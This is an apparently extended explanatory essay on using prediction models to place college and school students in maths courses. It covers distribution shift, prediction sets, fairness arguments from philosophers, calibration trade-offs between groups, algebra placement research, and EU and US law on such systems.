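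In a test on 3,033 Tennessee pupils, the researchers predicted second-grade test scores using first-grade maths scores as the early result. When they created a strong shift artificially, by shuffling pupils' features, their method explained more than twice as much of the variation as a model trained only on the older cohort's final results. For asylum seekers in the Netherlands, where the shift was real, the method predicted employment over two years with 20% to 25% less squared error than either the standard model or one that predicted first-year employment instead.

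### Declining to predict

A rule can also abstain. To decide when it should, the college can calculate a prediction set, which contains every outcome that the rule can't exclude at a chosen level of confidence. For each past student, ideally one held out from training, the college takes one minus the probability that the rule gave the actual outcome. A Low scorer who passed gets 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, and a High scorer who passed gets 0.15. The college then finds the smallest value that at least 80% of these students are at or below, which is 0.60. A new student's set contains each outcome with a value of 0.60 or less.

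The set contains only a pass for Middle and High scorers but both outcomes for Low scorers, so the college would not place Low scorers by score alone. The sets include the true outcome for 81.5% of students in the old cohort.

That figure holds for a new cohort only if the cohort comes from the same distribution. It would be 70% for the cohort with fewer ready students and 74% after the supervised final. Tibshirani and colleagues' version restores the guarantee under covariate shift by using importance weights, but it can't do so under concept shift.

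The weighted version also handles students who resemble almost no past students. It counts the new student as one more record, with the worst possible value and the student's own importance weight. If the past students' weights add up to 1,000 and the new student's weight is above 250, that record makes up more than 20% of the total, and the set has to contain both outcomes. In the ordinary version, the set will contain only a fail if a regression extrapolates to a 5% chance of passing for a student whose score is far below any in the records.

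The college could give the 300 Low scorers a second test. Suppose it correctly identifies 75% of the ready students and 75% of the unready ones. Then 90 of the 120 ready students would pass, and so would 45 of the 180 unready ones. Two-thirds of those who pass would be ready, which is above the 60% cut-off, so the college could put them all in the standard course. The number of under-placed students would fall from 120 to 30, but the 45 unready students who passed the test would fail the course. The college needs past results to know that the test is this accurate, and it has none for students unlike any it has taught before. It would have to judge directly whether those students know the algebra that the course assumes.

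Human review is the other option. In the fault-routing system that Mallick and colleagues studied, engineers take over when the model's accuracy becomes unstable. They are more accurate than the unstable model but slower, and the delays are expensive. TREWS is a more encouraging example of people and models working together. Feng and colleagues report that it reduced deaths in hospital by making doctors more likely to give antibiotics to high-risk patients. Neither case shows that a reviewer judges unfamiliar students well.

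There is even less evidence from placement. Wake County's leaders believed that teachers had missed able pupils, but the seven-college trial did not test human judgement, because both of its systems were automatic.

A college could test whether review helps by sending a random half of the students its rule can't place to a reviewer and the rest to the default course, then comparing the share of each half that passes the standard course within two years. If review raised that share from 60% to 70%, each half would need about 180 students for the difference to reach two standard errors.

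## When a wrong placement is also an unjust one

Of the 300 Low scorers at the invented college, 120 could have passed the standard course, and the rule sends all of them to the remedial one. Suppose one of them took the placement test with a fever and told no one, and another told the college he was taking it in his second language, but staff filed the note and forgot it. Both lose a term; the first student was unlucky, but the second can reasonably say the college wronged him.

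A correct placement can also be unjust. A college that kept a student out of the standard course because of his ethnicity would wrong him even if he would have failed. So something other than the error must make a placement unjust, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

### Facts the college could have used

People often object that statistical decisions fail to treat them as individuals. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen examined this objection in *"We Are All Different"* (2011). On his account, treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information reasonably available, statistical or not. The college failed to do this for the student whose note it forgot, but it did not fail the student with the fever, because it had no way of knowing about the illness.

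Much depends on what information counts as reasonably available. The seven-college algorithm was cheap to run, so a college that still relies on one test can't easily claim that school grades are unavailable. Sometimes the college already has useful information in its own test results. Education Week (2025) describes research by the education nonprofit TNTP, which found that pupils who had mastered certain earlier skills did better in algebra than others with similar general maths knowledge. A college that records every test answer but uses only the total score may be ignoring evidence of which skills a student has mastered.

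The same test applies to distribution shift. In the year of the supervised final, the invented college placed its Middle scorers using the best pass rate it had. By the end of term it knew the rate was too high. If it used the old rate again the next September, the new students would have a complaint that the first group lacked. Even the first group might have a complaint if the maths department had announced the new exam in spring and nobody had told the placement office.

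Lippert-Rasmussen doesn't think we must always treat people as individuals in this sense. Gathering more information can itself be insulting, for instance if a college interviewed only students from one ethnic group because that group's average score was low.

### Judged by other people's results

A Low scorer's 40% chance of passing comes from the results of 300 other people. A student could complain that it is unfair to be placed by how others did, and the complaint seems especially strong when those others merely went to the same school.

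Benjamin Eidelson, a legal philosopher, argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that treating people as individuals means respecting their autonomy. Decision-makers must give reasonable weight to available, relevant evidence of how people have shaped their own lives, and must not judge people's choices in a way that disparages their capacity to choose. A student's grades and choice of courses are evidence of this kind, but a school's past results are not, since few children choose their school. Under this view, a college could use the school's results as long as it still gave reasonable weight to what the student has done.

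The two accounts differ on interrupted schooling. A student who missed a year through illness did not choose to, so Eidelson's first condition gives the college no particular reason to ask about it. Lippert-Rasmussen's account does give it a reason, because the missed year affects the student's chance of passing. His account seems more useful for placement, though it has its own difficulty with group averages.

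The standard reply to this complaint, which Frederick Schauer defends in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), is that every judgement generalises. A teacher who says that a hard-working pupil will cope is relying on how other hard-working pupils got on, and an interviewer does the same with confident applicants. The reply is right about prediction in general, but an institution can still choose when to generalise and how firmly to act on it. *Can We Predict Third-Grade Proficiency in Kindergarten?*, from the American testing organisation NWEA, found that 1 in 10 children who started kindergarten in the bottom fifth were proficient in maths by the end of third grade. For children in the bottom fifth at the start of first grade, it was about 1 in 20. A school that made a permanent decision at the start of kindergarten would therefore misjudge about twice as large a share of these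 children as one that waited until first grade.

The reply also doesn't settle which groups an institution may use. NWEA (2026) announced that low-income students are under-represented among high achievers and more likely to lose ground. Blad (2026), in *Low-Income Students Less Likely to Remain in Top Tier for Math*, reports that the problem is worst in elementary school and presents it as a sign of unequal opportunities. First-generation students show a similar pattern, making up about 70% of students but less than 40% of those who reach excellence, according to *Five Facts about the First Generation Excellence Gap* (2025).

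A school could treat such findings as a reason to support these pupils. It could also treat them as a reason to expect less of a low-income pupil than of a richer one with the same score. Statistics gives some backing to the second use. Every test score contains some luck, and the usual estimate of a pupil's true level, which the psychologist Truman Kelley published in the 1920s, is

group average + reliability × (score − group average)

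Reliability runs from 0 for a test that measures only luck to 1 for a perfect one. Take a test with a reliability of 0.8, on which low-income pupils average 50 and others average 60. For a pupil who scores 80, the estimate is 74 in the first group and 76 in the second. With a cut-off of 75, the two pupils would go into different courses. (The formula also implies that high scorers from the lower-scoring group will on average fall further on a retest, so luck may explain part of NWEA's finding.)

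Many people would call these placements unjust even though the estimates are right on average. Lippert-Rasmussen's account seems to imply that the school should make them, because income is relevant and the school may well know it. A second test would avoid the conflict here, because the estimate depends less on the group when the school knows more about the pupil. If each pupil averaged 80 over two such tests, reliability would rise to 0.89 and the estimates to 76.7 and 77.8, both above the cut-off.

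### When most of the errors fall on one group

Long, Kuhfeld and Peters (2025), in *Unequal Access to 8th-Grade Algebra*, studied 162,000 eighth-graders in 22 American states. Among pupils who had scored in the top fifth in fifth grade, 84% of Asian pupils, 68% of white and Latino pupils, and 60% of Black pupils took algebra by eighth grade (NWEA, 2025). The gap between Black and white pupils is hard to defend if they were equally prepared, though preparation can vary somewhat within a band as wide as the top fifth.

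A rule that treats students with the same score alike can also produce unequal errors. Suppose the invented college's 1,000 entrants belong to two groups of 500, A and B. In both groups, 40% of Low scorers, 65% of Middle scorers and 85% of High scorers would pass, but group B has more Low scorers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low, Middle and High scorers | 100, 200, 200 | 200, 200, 100 |
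| Students who would pass the standard course | 340 | 295 |
| Of these, sent to the remedial course | 40 (12%) | 80 (27%) |
| Students who would fail it | 160 | 205 |
| Of these, sent to the standard course | 100 (63%) | 85 (41%) |

The rule is perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet a student in group B who could pass is more than twice as likely to be under-placed as one in the other group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan showed in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that this conflict is general. If a score is calibrated in two groups, the average prediction for students who pass and the average for students who fail can't both match across the groups, unless the groups pass at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

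Whether group B has a complaint against the college is a harder question. The college did not cause the difference in scores. But if group B's schools were worse because of earlier injustice, the placement rule adds a second disadvantage. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that this gives decision-makers a reason to avoid such rules, though other considerations can outweigh it. Real placement rules raise the same issue. Education Week (2026) reports on research by Dee and Huffaker into schools that automatically placed pupils with high enough scores in eighth-grade algebra. Only 13% of under-represented minority students in the schools offering the course met the criteria. Dee concluded that schools need to look harder at what happens before algebra.

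The college could set a lower cut-off for group B, but it would then treat students with the same score differently. Giving Low scorers the second test described earlier, which identified 75% of the ready students among them, would avoid this unequal treatment. If the test worked equally well in both groups, under-placement would fall to 3% of group A's ready students and 7% of group B's. The gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 4, but some more students would fail the standard course.

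### Reasons, appeals and teachers' judgement

A student who gets no reason for a placement can't tell whether the college used the wrong transcript. Explanations and appeals therefore improve accuracy, but they also matter when the placement was right, because people have an interest in responding to decisions that affect them. An appeal needs to consider something new, though, because a reviewer who looks at the same score and cut-off will usually reach the same decision.

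Appeals are also unfair, because confident families use them more. Most American schools decide who takes algebra using a mix of test scores, teachers' recommendations and parents' requests, which K-12 Dive reports can introduce bias. Long told Education Week (2025) that unconscious bias can affect subjective placements. Automatic enrolment instead places every pupil who qualifies unless their family opts out. *When Should Students Take Algebra?* (Blad, 2026) reports that ten states will require it for eighth-grade algebra.

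All this supports the reply that the alternatives to a placement model are also flawed. A model should be compared with the teacher or the single test it would replace, and the seven-college algorithm reduced disparities compared with a test. But a bad cut-off affects every student with the same score until somebody changes it, whereas one teacher's bad judgement affects one class. A college can, however, count and publish a rule's mistakes, and hardly anyone keeps such records of teachers' judgements.

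### What each error costs

A cut-off implies a judgement about which error is worse. Let F be the cost of failing the standard course and U the cost of an unnecessary remedial term. For a student whose chance of passing is p, the standard course has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and the remedial course one of pU. These are equal when

p = F / (F + U)

The invented college's cut-off of 60% makes sense if a failure is 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary remedial term. By the same arithmetic, Wake County's cut-off of 70% makes sense if a missed benchmark is 2.3 times as bad as a missed opportunity.

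The best recent evidence on these harms is about algebra placement. Kuhfeld, Long and Peters (2026), in *Getting algebra placement right*, used test scores from 55,000 American pupils. They counted a seventh-grader as ready for algebra if pupils with similar scores had at least a 50% chance of proficiency on a state algebra exam. About a quarter of seventh-graders nationally met that standard. In schools that offered algebra in eighth grade, nearly one in four ready pupils did not take it until ninth.

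They then compared pupils in the same school and the same tenth of prior scores who took algebra in different years. In the top tenth, those who took it in eighth grade scored five points higher at the end of the course than those who waited, even though the latter had an extra year of schooling. The gap was about two-thirds of a year's growth. In the bottom half, the timing made little difference, and both groups stayed below the proficiency benchmark.

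Delay may do further harm. Thurston Domina, an education researcher, told Blad that where pupils start in maths often limits how far they can go in high school. An EdTrust analysis of 23,000 ninth-graders, described in Education Week (2023), found that low-income high achievers who took advanced maths were more likely to graduate and to complete college. Yet most Black, Latino and low-income pupils who had passed algebra in middle school or scored in the top fifth in ninth grade never completed an advanced maths course.

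None of these comparisons is an experiment, so two pupils with the same score may differ in motivation, and teachers may have picked the keener one for early algebra. The results also do not mean that schools should put everyone in algebra early. California required eighth-grade algebra for all from 2008, with mixed results, and NWEA notes that large-scale algebra policies have had modest or even negative average effects on achievement. One possible reason is concept shift, because moving a whole year group changes the classes and the teachers, and a pupil with a given score may then do worse than a pupil with the same score did when few took the course.

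The evidence suggests that under-placement does well-prepared students considerable harm, while holding weaker students back often helps them little. Bergman and colleagues' estimate that only 10% of students benefited from remedial maths supports this. These findings favour lower cut-offs, with some caution, because an algebra score doesn't measure the discouragement or lost financial aid that can follow a failed college course. The seven colleges chose their cut-offs to keep pass rates steady, which protects the course's record but may do nothing for a student who had a 55% chance of passing and wanted to try.

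### Whether to predict individuals at all

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts which pupils are at risk of not graduating, so that schools can help them. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated it in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), using nearly a decade of data. The system accurately ranked pupils by risk. To measure its effect, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the thresholds for a risk label, who should have been nearly alike apart from the label. The system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the data couldn't rule out that it had no effect.

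They also argued that even if the individual predictions were accurate and the help worked, the state could have targeted help just as efficiently using only information about pupils' schools and districts, because risk is concentrated in certain places. For example, if two schools each have 500 pupils, and 100 will drop out of one and 10 out of the other, a programme with 500 places could reach 100 of the 110 by taking everyone at the first school. Perfect individual predictions would let it reach only 10 more. If each school had 55 future dropouts, choosing one school would reach only half of them, so the argument depends on how much dropout rates differ between schools.

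Research also suggests that family background matters a great deal. Georgetown University researchers reported that kindergartners with low maths scores and high-status families had a 71% chance of high status by age 25, compared with 31% for those with high scores and low-status families.

Labelling individual pupils also carries risks that helping a whole school avoids. The Markup, a news organisation, reported in 2023 that Wisconsin's own analysis had found a false-alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white ones. But the Wisconsin argument doesn't carry over fully to courses, because unneeded tutoring does a pupil little harm, whereas an unneeded remedial course takes up a term. A college system can use school-level information to decide where to send tutors, but using it to decide which course each student takes would hold back able students from schools with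 poor results.

Nevada made the opposite change, from a broad group to individual scores. It had treated low-income pupils as at risk when allocating extra money, then adopted a model from the software company Infinite Campus that estimates each pupil's chance of graduating. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that the number of pupils counted as at risk fell from more than 270,000 to fewer than 65,000. The definition of "at risk" had changed, so the new count isn't simply a more accurate version of the old one. A pupil from a poor family who is likely to graduate may still need help that costs money.

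Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan make a broader case in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They use the term for systems that apply machine learning to predict an individual's future and base a decision on it. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, they chose eight consequential systems and tested seven objections against them:

- a good prediction may not lead to a good decision
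- the recorded label may differ from what people care about
- the training data may not match the setting of use
- social outcomes are hard to predict
- performance differs between groups, and adjusting the algorithm can't fully fix this
- proper appeals use up much of the promised saving
- people change their behaviour to suit the model.

They found that all seven applied to every system and that redesign did not easily remove them. They concluded that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

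Most of these problems have already come up in placement, and the third is distribution shift itself. One reply is that placing students by a cut score on a single test also relies on a prediction, usually a worse one, and should carry the same burden of proof. The seven-college trial provides a better reply, because it measured the effects of decisions instead of the accuracy of forecasts, and students did somewhat better under the algorithm. But it doesn't answer the objection about shift, because a trial that ended in 2018 can't show that the same formulas would still work for students who learned maths during the pandemic.

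A college may also be able to avoid much of the prediction. Logue, Watanabe-Rose and Douglas (2016) ran a randomised trial at the City University of New York with students who had been assigned to remedial algebra. Some took it, and others went straight into college-level statistics with a weekly workshop. The pass rate was 56% in statistics and 39% in remedial algebra. Future engineers still need algebra, but the college had no need to predict whether many of the other students were ready for it.

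### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies some uses of AI in education as high-risk, including systems that assess what level of education a person will receive or can access, which covers a placement model. A cut score that staff set by hand would probably fall outside the Act's definition of AI, even if it made more mistakes than the model. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses of this kind to December 2, 2027.

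Several of those duties concern shift. Developers must use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and that take account of the place and setting where the system will run. They must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. A college that uses the system must monitor it and check that any input data the college controls are relevant and representative. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the next round's inputs. None of these duties requires a college to admit a few low scorers by lottery, so a college could monitor its model diligently and never learn how many students the model under-places.

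The Act also entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. It allows them in some cases, such as when the person explicitly consents, but that person can then usually ask for human review and contest the result. In the SCHUFA case in 2023, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A college that lets an adviser approve every score without reviewing it might face the same argument. These rights help a student whose record is wrong, but they don't require anyone to check whether the model is out of date.

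In the United States, the federal privacy law FERPA lets students ask a college to correct inaccurate records but gives them no right to challenge the rule the college applies to an accurate score. Civil-rights law bars institutions that receive federal money from discriminating by race or sex. But since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, private individuals can sue under the main provision on race only over intentional discrimination, which makes unequal error rates hard to challenge in court.

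California regulates placement more directly. A 2017 law, AB 705, stops community colleges from requiring remedial courses that delay a student's degree unless evidence, including school grades, shows that the student is highly unlikely to pass the college-level course. The invented college's Low scorers would be hard to describe as highly unlikely to pass, since 40% of them do. But a college that had always sent such students to the remedial course would have no results of its own to show that they would have failed the college-level one.
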